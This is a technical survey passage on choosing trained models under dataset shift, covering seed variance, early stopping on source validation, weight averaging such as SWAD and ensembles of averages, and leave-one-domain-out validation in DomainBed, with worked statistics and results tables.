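Models with similar accuracy can also learn different things. The researchers trained five copies of the language model BERT-large from different seeds and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to score how similar two sentences are. The scores of all 100 models correlated with human scores at 0.87 to 0.90. But the correlation between the models' gender associations for occupations and actual employment figures ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7.

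### Lucky seeds without a shift

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, found that even without a shift, repeating a training run many times and keeping the model with the highest validation score usually gains almost nothing. Jordan trained a small network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10. Test accuracy averaged 94.42% with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points. When Jordan split the test set in half, the runs that scored in the top quarter on one half beat the average run by only 0.02 points on the other.

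Most of the variation came from the limited size of the test set. Let ε_i be the share of runs that misclassify image *i*. If a run's errors on different images are independent, the variance of test accuracy over *n* images is Σε_i(1 − ε_i)/*n*². The formula gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points, compared with the 0.149 that Jordan observed. The excess variance comes from real differences between runs and implies that their true accuracies, on unlimited data from the source domain, have a standard deviation of only 0.033 points.

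Noise in measured source validation accuracy limits how well it can rank repeated runs on any target. Across 1,000 ImageNet runs of a smaller network, ResNet-18, the standard deviation was 0.118 points for measured accuracy and 0.034 for true accuracy. Even if true source accuracy correlated perfectly with target accuracy, measured accuracy would correlate with target accuracy at only 0.034/0.118 = 0.29, assuming the noise is unrelated to the target. That limit applies to ImageNet's validation set of 50,000 images. With 5,000 images, it would be about 0.09.

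Some training procedures produce real differences in quality even without a shift. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The true standard deviation between runs was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger, whose fine-tuning is known to be unstable. Keeping the best of many runs, as Dodge and colleagues proposed in 2020, is therefore reasonable for the larger model, but for the smaller one it mostly overfits the validation set.

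### Why a shift exposes the differences

Jordan also tested the 1,000 ImageNet networks on other collections. The true standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.071 points on the test set that Recht and colleagues built to match ImageNet. It was 0.179 on ObjectNet, 0.181 on a collection of artistic renditions and 0.257 on sketches. These estimates exclude the noise from finite test sets, so the networks did differ more on the shifted images.

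ImageNet accuracy explained less than 1% of the variance in accuracy on any of the other collections. Accuracy on one shifted collection was also a poor predictor of accuracy on another. Accuracy on sketches explained 14% of the variance on artistic renditions, which include many drawings, but only 0.1% on ObjectNet. A seed that does well in one deployment may therefore have no advantage in the next.

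One possible reason is that the source data leave parts of a model unconstrained. Suppose a linear classifier learns from images in which one corner pixel is always black (value zero). That pixel's weight has no effect on predictions for these images, so source accuracy doesn't depend on it and plain gradient descent leaves it at its random starting value. But if the pixel is bright in the target images, the random weight affects every prediction. Cohen-Wang and colleagues analysed logistic regression in 2024 and found that inputs outside the range of the source data can increase the variation between runs in this way. Jordan takes the larger spread on sketches as support for their theory.

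Removing a single source of randomness would not stop training runs from differing. When Jordan multiplied one starting weight by 1.001 and changed nothing else, the two networks disagreed on 5.14% of test images after 128 passes through the training data, compared with 5.19% for networks with entirely different seeds. A developer can make a run repeatable by fixing every seed, but this only produces the same arbitrary candidate each time.

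### Speech, language-model probes and tables

Seeds can matter far more on the target than they did in the ImageNet experiments. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, fine-tuned a speech-recognition model with six seeds on 460 hours of LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded audiobooks. The six runs' word error rates (wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words spoken) were within 0.04 points of each other on held-out LibriSpeech but spread over 8.57 points on Common Voice, a more varied collection of recordings.

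Of the six runs, the one with the lowest error on LibriSpeech had the highest error on Common Voice, so source validation would have selected the worst run for the target. If source and target error were unrelated, this would happen one time in six, so it is not good evidence that they are inversely related. Three runs of a model with a decoder four times as large differed by up to 0.06 points on LibriSpeech and 2.66 points on Common Voice.

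All the runs started from the same pretrained weights, so the seed could change only the order of the training data and which parts of the network dropout switched off. Without dropout, at least 78% of the seed's effect on differences between groups of speakers remained, which suggests that data order was the main cause. Ginjala and colleagues found that training on 960 hours of more varied speech weakened the seed's effect. But going from 100 to 460 hours of clean speech strengthened it, so more data of the same kind may not help.

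In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) found that seed variation grew with the size of the shift. They studied probes, small networks that estimate from a language model's internal activity whether its answer is reliable. Their score is 1 for a perfect ranking of answers by reliability and 0 for a random one. The table shows the mean score over five seeds, with the standard deviation in brackets, for probes tested on science questions.

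| Training data | Probe on a middle layer | Probe on the top layer |
|---|---|---|
| The same dataset | 0.62 (0.03) | 0.57 (0.03) |
| Several other datasets | 0.51 (0.07) | 0.08 (0.12) |
| Datasets for a different task | 0.29 (0.10) | −0.02 (0.18) |

The original single run of the top-layer probe scored −0.33 after training on a different task, which looks much worse than guessing, but the average over five seeds is close to guessing. Averaging over three test datasets reduced the middle-layer deviations to 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05. That makes comparisons between methods more reliable, but the larger deviation still applies to someone who uses one probe on one dataset.

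Seeds seem to matter less for tabular data, where each example is a row of recorded values. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) tested five types of model with three seeds on each of three datasets. It reports "minimal variation" in both the source and target domains, with overlapping confidence intervals in nearly every case. Each repeat included a new hyperparameter search, so the seed could affect the result in more ways than when only training is repeated.

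Part of this stability may reflect the choice of models. When predicting high blood pressure in people from a different weight category, the three runs of CatBoost, which combines decision trees, were within 0.1 points of each other on the target. The three runs of a simple neural network ranged from 66.4% to 66.9% on the source and from 58.3% to 59.8% on the target. The target test set had more than 500,000 people, so sampling error cannot explain the spread on the target.

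Overlapping intervals are weak evidence of stability when the test set is small. On data about colleges, one transformer's target accuracy ranged from 83.0% to 85.9%, but the intervals overlapped because there were only 1,352 target examples. Gardner and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between source and target accuracy over all their tasks and models. That correlation partly reflects differences in difficulty between tasks, so it gives little information about how repeats rank on one task.

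### What choosing among repeats can gain

A simple model shows how much a developer can expect to gain by training *K* repeats and keeping the one with the highest validation score. Let μ_T and σ_T be the mean and standard deviation of target accuracy over repeats, and let *r* be the correlation between validation score and target accuracy. If the two are jointly normal, a repeat's target accuracy is

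*a*_T = μ_T + σ_T(*rZ* + √(1 − *r*²)*E*),

where *Z* is its validation score in standard units and *E* is an independent standard normal variable. Choosing the highest validation score raises the expected value of *Z* from 0 to *m*_K, the expected maximum of *K* independent standard normal variables. It does nothing for *E*. The expected gain over a randomly chosen repeat is therefore *r*σ_T*m*_K. Oracle selection gains σ_T*m*_K, so the expected selection gap is (1 − *r*)σ_T*m*_K.

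With ten repeats, *m*_K is 1.54. If σ_T is 2.25 points, close to the figure for ResNet-50 on pixelated images, and *r* is 0.2, selecting by source validation gains 0.2 × 2.25 × 1.54 = 0.7 points, compared with 3.5 for oracle selection.

| Repeats | *m*_K | Gain from source validation | Gain from oracle selection | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
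| 10 | 1.54 | 0.7 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 1.0 | 5.1 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.1 | 5.6 | 4.5 |

More repeats increase the gain slowly and widen the selection gap, because the best candidate improves faster than the selected one. Even with ten repeats, the selected run's target accuracy has a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, nearly as much as a random run's, and a 38% chance of being below the average for all repeats.

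Many gains would be smaller. For ResNet-50 on ObjectNet, where σ_T is 0.2 and the rank correlation is 0.22, choosing the run with the highest validation score out of ten raises expected target accuracy by about 0.07 points. For BiT on ObjectNet, the gain is about 0.4 points. If *r* is negative, choosing the highest validation score lowers expected target accuracy, and choosing from more runs lowers it further.

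This model is idealized, since accuracies need not be normally distributed, particularly if a few runs fail badly. The correlation is also hard to estimate, even with target labels. With σ_T at 2.25 points, the correlation interval from −0.06 to 0.47 for ResNet-50 on ObjectNet would correspond to anything from a loss of 0.2 points in target accuracy to a gain of 1.6. The calculation applies only to repeats of one training procedure. Candidates with different architectures or hyperparameters can differ much more in source accuracy, so validation scores may be more informative for them.

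### How many repeats to run and report

When validation scores are only weakly related to target accuracy, a few repeats give most of the achievable gain. In the example, going from five repeats to ten adds less than 0.2 points. A developer who has already trained several models could instead average their predictions, so that the result depends less on any one seed. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra, 2025) lists medical imaging results in which averaging reduced the deviation between runs from 0.017 to 0.006 for outlining the prostate and from 0.024 to 0.005 for classifying lymph nodes. However, every model in the average has to run on every new input.

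Comparing two training procedures requires more repeats. The difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation of √2σ, so two single runs must differ by about 1.96 × √2σ = 2.77σ before the difference exceeds ordinary seed variation. This threshold, which Ginjala and colleagues use, is 6.2 points when σ = 2.25 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of *d* between the procedures' averages, a researcher needs about 15.7σ²/*d*² repeats of each. With the same σ, that is 20 repeats for a two-point difference and 80 for a one-point difference.

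A larger test set does not remove this uncertainty. Sanchez and colleagues simulated how often a paper names the wrong method as the better one. They added a seed variance of δ² for each method to the variance from the finite test set. As the test set grows, the variance from its finite size shrinks, but the two methods' combined seed variance of 2δ² remains. With δ at one point, a method that leads by one point has a 24% chance of being the worse one even on an unlimited test set, and the lead must reach 2.3 points to reduce that chance to 5%. Sanchez and colleagues found that a lead of more than three points was necessary on test sets of realistic size.

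Their δ of one point is uncertain because it comes from studies with 16 to 188 test cases. Jordan's results imply that some of the variation in those studies was test-set noise, which the simulation counts a second time, so one point may be too high for large test sets from the source domain. It may be too low for a shifted target, as the pixelated images show.

Researchers should report the mean, the standard deviation and the number of repeats rather than the best run alone. The standard deviation is imprecise when there are few repeats, with a relative error of about 35% for five repeats and 24% for ten.

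A developer without target labels cannot measure σ_T, but can count how often repeats disagree on unlabelled target inputs. D'Amour and colleagues found that pairs of ResNet-50 repeats disagreed on 24.5% of ImageNet images from the classes that ObjectNet covers and on 50.9% of ObjectNet images. But the repeats' accuracies on ObjectNet had a standard deviation of only 0.2 points, so repeats can disagree often without one being much more accurate than another.

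## Early stopping on a source validation set

Early stopping keeps the checkpoint with the best source validation score from a single training run. Under dataset shift, source accuracy can level off while target accuracy still changes by several points. When this happens, the choice between models with very different target accuracy depends on a handful of validation examples.

### How early stopping works

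The developer trains the model for a set number of steps, saves a checkpoint, scores it on held-out source examples, and repeats. Training ends at a fixed limit, or when the score has not improved for several checks in a row. The developer then uses the checkpoint with the best score.

Source accuracy usually climbs quickly, levels off, and may eventually fall as the model memorises its training examples. Early stopping is good at rejecting weak early checkpoints and badly overfitted late ones, but much less reliable at choosing between checkpoints on the plateau, where the scores are nearly equal. This hardly matters when the domains match, because those checkpoints are about equally good, but under a shift they may differ substantially in target accuracy.

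In the invented example below, two runs have the same target accuracy at every checkpoint. Their scores on 1,000 source validation examples never differ by more than 0.3 points.

| Checkpoint | Target accuracy | Source score, run 1 | Source score, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 92.0% | 92.3% |
| 2 | 70% | 96.1% | 95.8% |
| 3 | 75% | 97.4% | 97.1% |
| 4 | 73% | 97.2% | 97.2% |
| 5 | 69% | 97.1% | 97.0% |
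| 6 | 66% | 97.2% | 97.4% |

Early stopping selects checkpoint 3 in the first run, with a selection gap of zero, and checkpoint 6 in the second, with a gap of nine points. In both runs the selected checkpoint leads by two of the 1,000 validation examples, or 0.2 points. If two checkpoints disagree on 2% of the examples, the difference between their scores has a standard error of √20/1,000, or about 0.45 points, so this lead is very weak evidence that the selected checkpoint is better.

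A larger validation set would reduce this noise, but if checkpoint 6 really has the higher source accuracy, early stopping would then make the wrong choice every time. The same would happen on Camelyon17, where target accuracy usually fell as source accuracy rose across epochs.

### Ten runs of multilingual BERT

Keung, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Use English Dev*, documented this instability in models that learn a task in English and then perform it in other languages. They used mBERT, a version of BERT pretrained on text in many languages. For one task, the document classification task MLDoc, they fine-tuned it on 10,000 English documents, saved a checkpoint after every 2% of the training data, and kept the one with the highest accuracy on 1,000 English validation documents. They did this with ten different seeds and tested each selected checkpoint on 4,000 documents in each of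 seven other languages.

| Language | Lowest of ten runs | Highest of ten runs | Spread (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (validation) | 96.8% | 97.7% | 0.9 |
| Spanish | 77.7% | 82.3% | 4.6 |
| German | 81.7% | 87.6% | 5.9 |
| Italian | 63.2% | 69.2% | 6.0 |
| Japanese | 60.6% | 67.7% | 7.1 |
| Russian | 64.5% | 71.7% | 7.2 |
| Chinese | 62.6% | 70.2% | 7.6 |
| French | 63.4% | 78.4% | 15.0 |

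The English scores are close together partly because each is the highest score its run reached. The spreads in the other languages are much too large to be sampling error. With 4,000 test documents and accuracy near 70%, the difference between two runs has a standard error of about one point.

Accuracy also swung by several points within a run. To measure how well English scores followed these swings, Keung and colleagues drew random pairs of checkpoints whose target-language test accuracy differed by at least half a point. They then counted how often English validation accuracy had changed in the same direction. On MLDoc, this happened between 42% of the time (Japanese) and 59% (Spanish), with French at 57%. Guessing would give 50%. Validation accuracy in the target language changed in the same direction as test accuracy at least 90% of the time.

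Ignoring ties, an agreement of *p* corresponds to a Kendall rank correlation of 2*p* − 1, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. The MLDoc figures are therefore equivalent to correlations between −0.16 and 0.18.

English validation did better on some languages in the second task, XNLI, in which a model decides how one sentence relates logically to another. Accuracy across the ten runs varied by 0.9 points in English, 1.7 in French and 4.3 in Thai. English validation matched the direction of change in French accuracy 88% of the time, about as often as French validation did (87%). But it matched only 56% of the time for Thai and 35% for Turkish, so Turkish accuracy usually fell when English accuracy rose.

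### Forgetting as an explanation

Keung and colleagues attribute such falls to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier skills while training on something new. mBERT learned to represent many languages during pretraining, but fine-tuning optimizes only its English performance. An update that slightly improves the model's performance in English can therefore worsen its performance in Turkish, and the decline will not show up on the English validation set.

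XNLI fits this account well because its test sets are translations of the English one, so a change in content cannot explain why Turkish accuracy falls. Noise in the English scores is not enough to explain it either. Noise pulls agreement towards 50% but should not push it below that, and English validation on XNLI agreed with the English test set 90% of the time.

The paper suggests forgetting as the likely cause but has no experiment that isolates it. Forgetting explains a steady decline better than it explains the 15-point spread in French accuracy on MLDoc, where French and English accuracy moved in the same direction slightly more often than in opposite directions. Part of that spread may come from underspecification.

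### Why one run is not enough to test a stopping rule

Someone with target labels from an earlier deployment can use them to test whether early stopping is reliable, but the test has to cover several independent training runs. If the rule is picking at random from a plateau on which half the checkpoints are good, it will choose a good one half the time in a single run, but only about 3% of the time in all of five runs. The worst result matters as well as the average, because a deployed model usually comes from one run.

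Published results had already varied in the same way. Keung and colleagues compared the accuracies reported in four papers for mBERT fine-tuned on MLDoc. English accuracy ranged only from 93.2% to 94.2%, but Japanese accuracy ranged from 56.5% to 73.2%. A new method could appear to beat an old one by ten points just because its run stopped at a checkpoint that happened to score higher in the target language.

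They recommend that researchers also report an oracle result, with the checkpoint chosen on target-language validation data. On XNLI the best oracle result in ten runs was 57.3% for Thai, two points above the best result with English selection, while for French the two were equal at 74.6%. Reporting the oracle makes comparisons between papers fairer. (Later researchers trained a separate model to choose among such checkpoints, a method that belongs with the validators that use unlabelled target data.)

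### Averaging the weights along a run

Instead of looking for the best checkpoint, a developer can average many of them. Arpit, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Ensemble of Averages*, keep a running average of the network's weights during training. If θ_t is the vector of weights after step *t* and averaging starts at step *t*₀, the averaged weights are θ̂_t = θ_t up to *t*₀, and after that

θ̂_t = ((*t* − *t*₀)/(*t* − *t*₀ + 1)) θ̂_(t−1) + (1/(*t* − *t*₀ + 1)) θ_t.

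This is the mean of all the weights since *t*₀, computed without storing them. If *t*₀ is 100 and one weight takes the values 2, 4 and 9 at steps 100, 101 and 102, its average is 2, then 3, then 5. Training continues from the unaveraged weights. By step 5,000, each new θ_t contributes 1/4,901 of the average, so the random movements of individual steps largely cancel.

At each check, the developer scores the averaged model on the source validation set, and early stopping selects among the averaged models. Selecting by the unaveraged model's score would bring back the noise that averaging removes.

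Arpit and colleagues tested this on TerraIncognita, a collection of wildlife photographs from four camera locations. They trained on three locations, used the fourth as the target, and scored each model every 300 steps. For each run, they computed the rank correlation between source validation accuracy and target accuracy across checkpoints. The single-model figures below are means over runs. The last two columns give the same correlation for ensembles of six models.

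| Target location | Single model | Single model, averaged weights | Ensemble | Ensemble of averaged models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L100 | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| L38 | 0.12 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.95 |
| L43 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| L46 | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.08 | 0.61 |

Averaging raised the single-model correlation in 19 of 22 target domains across five image collections. The exceptions were two domains in VLCS and the photographs in PACS, which also contains paintings, cartoons and sketches. On the PACS photographs, the correlation fell from 0.09 to −0.38.

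For ensembles, averaging lowered the correlation in two cases, L43 and the PACS photographs (from −0.12 to −0.52). A run of 5,000 steps has only about 17 checks, which gives a single rank correlation a standard error of roughly 0.25, so the drop at L43 could be due to chance.

Source and target accuracy can be highly correlated within a run without source validation improving the choice of checkpoint. An averaged model changes slowly, so both can rise smoothly for the whole run. Their rank correlation is then close to 1, but keeping the last checkpoint would work equally well. Much of the benefit of averaging comes from making neighbouring checkpoints more alike, so choosing the wrong one loses less target accuracy.

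Arpit and colleagues found that target accuracy was highest when averaging began near the start of fine-tuning, and they fixed the starting step *t*₀ at 100 for every dataset. They chose this value after seeing target results on PACS and TerraIncognita, so their scores on those two datasets may be slightly optimistic. Starting this early also depends on using a pretrained network, whose weights are already reasonable at step 100.

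### Combining several runs

A developer who averages models along one training run must still choose between runs. An ensemble of averages avoids this choice by combining the averaged models from all the runs. Arpit and colleagues trained six models per target domain with different seeds, hyperparameters and splits of the source data, and used source validation to select an averaged model from each run. For each new image, they averaged the six models' logits (the scores that a softmax function turns into probabilities) and predicted the class with the highest average.

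| Method | TerraIncognita | Five collections, ResNet-50 | Five collections, larger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 48.3% | 64.0% | 70.6% |
| Single model, averaged weights | 50.3% | 66.5% | 75.6% |
| Ensemble of six | 49.2% | 66.8% | 74.7% |
| Ensemble of six averaged models | 52.3% | 68.0% | 76.6% |

Weight averaging alone did about as well as an ordinary ensemble of six models, with a sixth of the compute per prediction. Combining the two added another 1.0 to 1.5 points across the five collections.

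Arpit and colleagues explain the gains with a bias-variance decomposition. Let *f* be the class probabilities from one run and f̄ the combined prediction of all possible runs. The cross-entropy loss CE(*y*, *f*) is minus the logarithm of the probability that *f* gives to the correct label *y*, and KL(f̄, *f*) measures how far *f* is from f̄. Then, averaging over runs and target examples,

E[CE(*y*, *f*)] = E[CE(*y*, f̄)] + E[KL(f̄, *f*)].

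The left side is the expected loss of a single run. The first term on the right is the loss of the combined prediction (the bias), and the second is the disagreement between runs (the variance). The variance cannot be negative, so the combined prediction has a lower expected loss than a single run whenever runs disagree. The equation holds for target examples as well as source examples because it requires no assumption about their distribution. It is exact if f̄ is the normalised geometric mean of the runs' probabilities, which averaging their logits produces.

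For example, suppose two runs on a two-class problem give the correct class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. Their losses are 0.11 and 1.20, with a mean of 0.65. Averaging their logits gives a probability of 0.66 and a loss of 0.41, which is 0.24 lower than the mean.

A model with averaged weights should behave approximately like an ensemble of the checkpoints it averages, provided their weights lie close together. In a Taylor expansion around the mean weights, the first-order terms cancel, so the average of the checkpoints' outputs is the averaged model's output plus a second-order term. On 1,000 target images from L46, these second-order terms clustered near zero, while the logits covered a much wider range.

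The argument has several limits:

- It compares the ensemble with an average run, so one lucky run may still beat the ensemble.
- It applies to loss. Accuracy can fall on images that most runs get wrong, because the ensemble outvotes the minority that were right.
- Combining runs does not reduce the bias. If every run relies on colour where shape would be the safer cue, so does the ensemble.
- Checkpoints of one run make similar mistakes, so averaging thousands of them removes less variance than their number suggests.

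A developer who averages along each run can trust early stopping somewhat more within a run, but averaging did not make source validation a reliable way to choose between runs. Arpit and colleagues found that source and target accuracy correlated poorly across independent runs on PACS and TerraIncognita, with or without averaging.

Averaging the weights of different runs would avoid having to run six networks, but the runs have to be compatible. Schmidt, Vulić and Glavaš (2023), in *Free Lunch*, point out that the new output layer starts from different random weights in each run, which leads the runs to unrelated solutions. They trained one model, froze its output layer, and reused that layer in all later runs. Averaging across runs then helped on most tasks. The greedy "model soup", as described in *Barycentric Anchored Weight Search for Robust Model Merging* (2026), adds a model to the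 average only if validation accuracy improves. If the validation data come from the source, the choice of models again depends on the source ranking.

### SWAD and a fixed number of steps

*SWAD* (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021) had earlier averaged the weights from every training step between a start and an end point chosen using the source validation loss. Averaging starts at the first validation check whose loss is no higher than at the next two, and ends when the loss stays above a multiple of its starting value, usually 1.3, for six checks in a row. For example, if the loss is 0.40 at the start, averaging continues until six consecutive losses exceed 0.52.

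SWAD raised average target accuracy over the same five collections to 66.9%, which is 3.6 points above the published result for ordinary training and 2.7 points above Cha and colleagues' own rerun of it. Arpit and colleagues' running average reached 66.5% without requiring a choice of window. On the larger network, each method gained about five points over its own baseline. The choice of window therefore seems to matter little if the average covers most of the run.

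Averaging over a short window in the wrong place lowers accuracy. On PACS and VLCS, averaging every step from 4,000 to 5,000 gave a mean target accuracy of 81.7%, against 83.0% for SWAD's window, which is chosen by a loose rule based on the validation loss. Cha and colleagues also tried optimising the validation score directly, by choosing the window whose averaged model scored best on source validation, but this reached only 82.4%.

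They argue that averaging helps because it finds flat minima, regions where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. They prove that target error is below the sum of the worst source loss near the chosen weights and terms for the distance between the domains and for sample size. The proof assumes that one labelling rule holds in every domain, which excludes concept shift. Averaging doesn't reduce the distance term, so the bound is loose when the shift is large.

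Source validation can favour the wrong method. In their experiments, CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, raised source accuracy on PACS from 96.6% to 97.6% but lowered target accuracy from 85.3% to 83.8%.

The simplest alternative is to fix the number of training steps in advance and keep the last checkpoint. Schmidt and colleagues compared this with early stopping and averaging in a follow-up to the mBERT study. They fine-tuned XLM-R, a newer multilingual model, on English data for four tasks with five seeds each. Their averaged model is the mean of the checkpoints from the end of each epoch. The last column shows results when the checkpoint is chosen for each language using target labels.

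| Task | Last checkpoint | Best on English validation | Average of all checkpoints | Best on target validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence relations | 61.8 | 61.9 | 62.8 | 62.3 |
| Question answering | 54.2 | 54.8 | 54.9 | 56.5 |
| Finding names | 47.1 | 47.4 | 49.3 | 51.0 |
| Tagging parts of speech | 68.1 | 68.1 | 68.0 | 68.8 |

Choosing the checkpoint on English validation data gained at most 0.6 points over using the last checkpoint. It also failed to protect against training for too long, which is the main purpose of early stopping. When Schmidt and colleagues doubled the training length twice on the task of finding names, the chosen checkpoint's score fell from 48.8 to 47.4 and then to 46.9, while the averaged model's score stayed between 49.1 and 49.3.

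Averaging did worse on question answering, which had only 3,696 training examples. With half the usual number of steps, the averaged model scored 52.7, below the 54.0 of the checkpoint chosen on English data, because the average included early checkpoints that had not yet learned the task. Schmidt and colleagues suggest using source validation to remove such checkpoints before averaging. This is a safer use of source validation because an untrained model differs from a trained one much more than checkpoints on the plateau differ from each other.

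### Fine-tuning large language models

Early stopping has the same weakness in larger models. Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems for ten epochs. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed, and its variant PiSSA. They selected an epoch by validation accuracy or perplexity, which is low when the model gives the reference solutions a high probability. "Source" below is accuracy on two test sets close to the training data, and "target" is accuracy on other mathematics benchmarks.

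| Method | Selected by | Epoch | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Validation accuracy | 9 | 53.0% | 67.9% |
| LoRA | Validation perplexity | 2 | 51.7% | 70.6% |
| LoRA | Target accuracy (oracle) | 1 | 51.3% | 71.3% |
| PiSSA | Validation accuracy | 10 | 51.4% | 65.5% |
| PiSSA | Validation perplexity | 2 | 48.5% | 65.5% |
| PiSSA | Target accuracy (oracle) | 1 | 48.6% | 68.0% |

Validation accuracy kept rising slowly, so selecting by it picked late epochs, with selection gaps of 3.4 and 2.5 points. Perplexity started to rise early, so selecting by it picked the second epoch, which nearly closed the gap for LoRA but not for PiSSA. Ruan and colleagues recommend training for one to four epochs, or choosing the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy among those with acceptable perplexity. The runs were not repeated with different seeds, so the difference between LoRA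 and PiSSA could be due to chance.

In one LoRA run, averaging the weights from epochs 3 and 10 produced a model whose mean target accuracy was 1.2 points higher than epoch 3's and 3.3 points higher than epoch 10's. The merged model also beat both checkpoints on the source test sets.

A larger study found little benefit from checkpoint selection even when the test data closely resembled the validation data. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) analysed 60 fine-tuning runs on mathematics, with about 300 validation examples per run. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy changed test accuracy by 0.01 points compared with keeping the last checkpoint (95% interval −0.33 to 0.35). Choosing by validation loss, which ranks checkpoints in the same order as perplexity, lowered test accuracy by 0.70 points. Twelve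 new runs on commonsense questions, with 1,024 validation questions, showed a similar pattern.

The best and worst checkpoints in a run differed by a median of 3.5 points. Chang and colleagues split the test questions in half and chose the best checkpoint on one half. That checkpoint beat the last one by 1.33 points on that half but by only 0.05 on the other, so much of its apparent advantage was luck, as Jordan found for seeds.

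These results are consistent with the perplexity result for LoRA. In both studies, selecting by loss or perplexity lost some accuracy on data similar to the source, and in the LoRA run it improved accuracy on less similar data. A developer who expects a shift may accept that loss, but cannot use source data to confirm the gain.

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, give the strongest recent evidence for choosing models by validation loss. They fine-tuned models for four business tasks and had a language model grade the outputs. Among runs that differed only in learning rate and batch size, those with lower loss tended to receive higher grades, with rank correlations between −0.38 and −0.88. The relation did not hold between model families. On some tasks, Llama models had lower loss than Qwen models of similar size but received lower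 grades.

Those grades measure quality on the task the models trained for. In a separate experiment with more epochs, quality on the task stopped improving after about two epochs, while the models got worse at following general instructions. A validation set drawn only from the business task would not show that decline, just as English validation did not show the decline in Turkish.

O'Neill and colleagues also found that flatness did not reliably predict quality on the task among models with similar loss. Across eight models from two optimisers, however, flatter models followed general instructions better (rank correlation 0.71). This gives the flat-minima explanation some support, although eight models are few and the optimiser may affect both flatness and instruction following.

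Developers now also average checkpoints in pretraining. *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (2025) reports that scores on individual tasks often fluctuate between checkpoints and proposes averaging the weights of adjacent checkpoints or taking a majority vote of their answers. For the language model A.X K2, the developers released a weighted average of the last six pretraining checkpoints, with more weight on recent ones. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) states that such averages were consistently stronger than any single checkpoint they included. The six were only about 1.6 billion training tokens apart, so this average smooths out noise at the end of training but cannot restore an ability that the model lost much earlier.

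## Holding out or altering source data to imitate the shift

A developer with no target data can build a validation set that differs from the training data, either by holding out a whole source domain or by altering source examples. This assumes that a candidate model that does well under the imitation shift will also do well under the real one. In tests on images, such validation has helped a lot when the candidates came from very different training methods, but little or not at all when they differed only in hyperparameters.

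### Pooled and leave-one-domain-out validation

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe two ways to use several labelled source domains. The first, pooled source validation, is ordinary source validation on a single set of held-out examples from all the source domains. It assumes that the target distribution is similar to the source distribution.

Leave-one-domain-out validation tests each hyperparameter setting on domains held out of training. If the sources are hospitals A, B and C, then for each setting the developer trains one model on A and B and scores it on C, trains another on A and C and scores it on B, and trains a third on B and C and scores it on A. The developer then uses the setting with the highest average score to train a new model on all three hospitals. This method assumes that the source and target domains are all drawn from one larger population of domains, and its goal is the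 best expected accuracy over that population.

Leave-one-domain-out validation selects a hyperparameter setting, not a trained model. The developer then trains the final model on all the source domains, which leaves no held-out domain to test it on, so the method cannot be used to choose between random seeds. The final model also trains on more domains than the models that were scored. With three source hospitals, each scored model trains on two and the final model on all three, and the best setting for two hospitals may not be the best for three.

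### The DomainBed comparison of 2020

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used DomainBed to compare nine training algorithms on seven image collections. They tried 20 random hyperparameter settings for each algorithm and target domain, and repeated the whole study three times. The table shows target accuracy for ERM (empirical risk minimization), which here means plain training on the pooled source data.

| Collection | Pooled validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle selection |
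|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST (digits in two colours) | 52.0% | 34.2% | 58.5% |
| Rotated MNIST (digits at six angles) | 98.0% | 98.0% | 98.1% |
| VLCS (photographs from four datasets) | 77.4% | 76.8% | 77.8% |
| PACS (four styles of picture) | 85.7% | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| Office-Home (objects in four styles) | 67.5% | 67.3% | 67.1% |
| TerraIncognita (wildlife cameras) | 47.2% | 46.2% | 52.7% |
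| DomainNet (six styles, 345 classes) | 41.2% | 40.8% | 41.6% |
| Average | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |

Pooled validation had a higher average than leave-one-domain-out validation for all nine algorithms. For ERM the difference was 3.2 points, but Colored MNIST accounts for about four fifths of that. Without Colored MNIST, the ERM averages are 69.5% and 68.7%, a difference of 0.8 points. For CORAL, an algorithm that matches the means and covariances of features across domains, the difference without Colored MNIST is 0.2 points.

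The design of Colored MNIST explains why leave-one-domain-out does so badly on it. Colour matches the label for 90% of images in one domain, 80% in another and 10% in the third. Shape indicates the right label for only 75% of images in every domain, because the dataset's creators flipped a quarter of the labels. Suppose the 90% domain is the target. A model trained only on the 80% domain learns to follow colour, which is more reliable there than shape, and then scores about 10% on the 10% domain. A model trained only on the 10% domain learns the opposite colour rule and scores about 20% on the 80% domain. The two scores average 15%, so leave-one-domain-out ranks the setting that produced them below one so poor that the model learns nothing and scores 50%.

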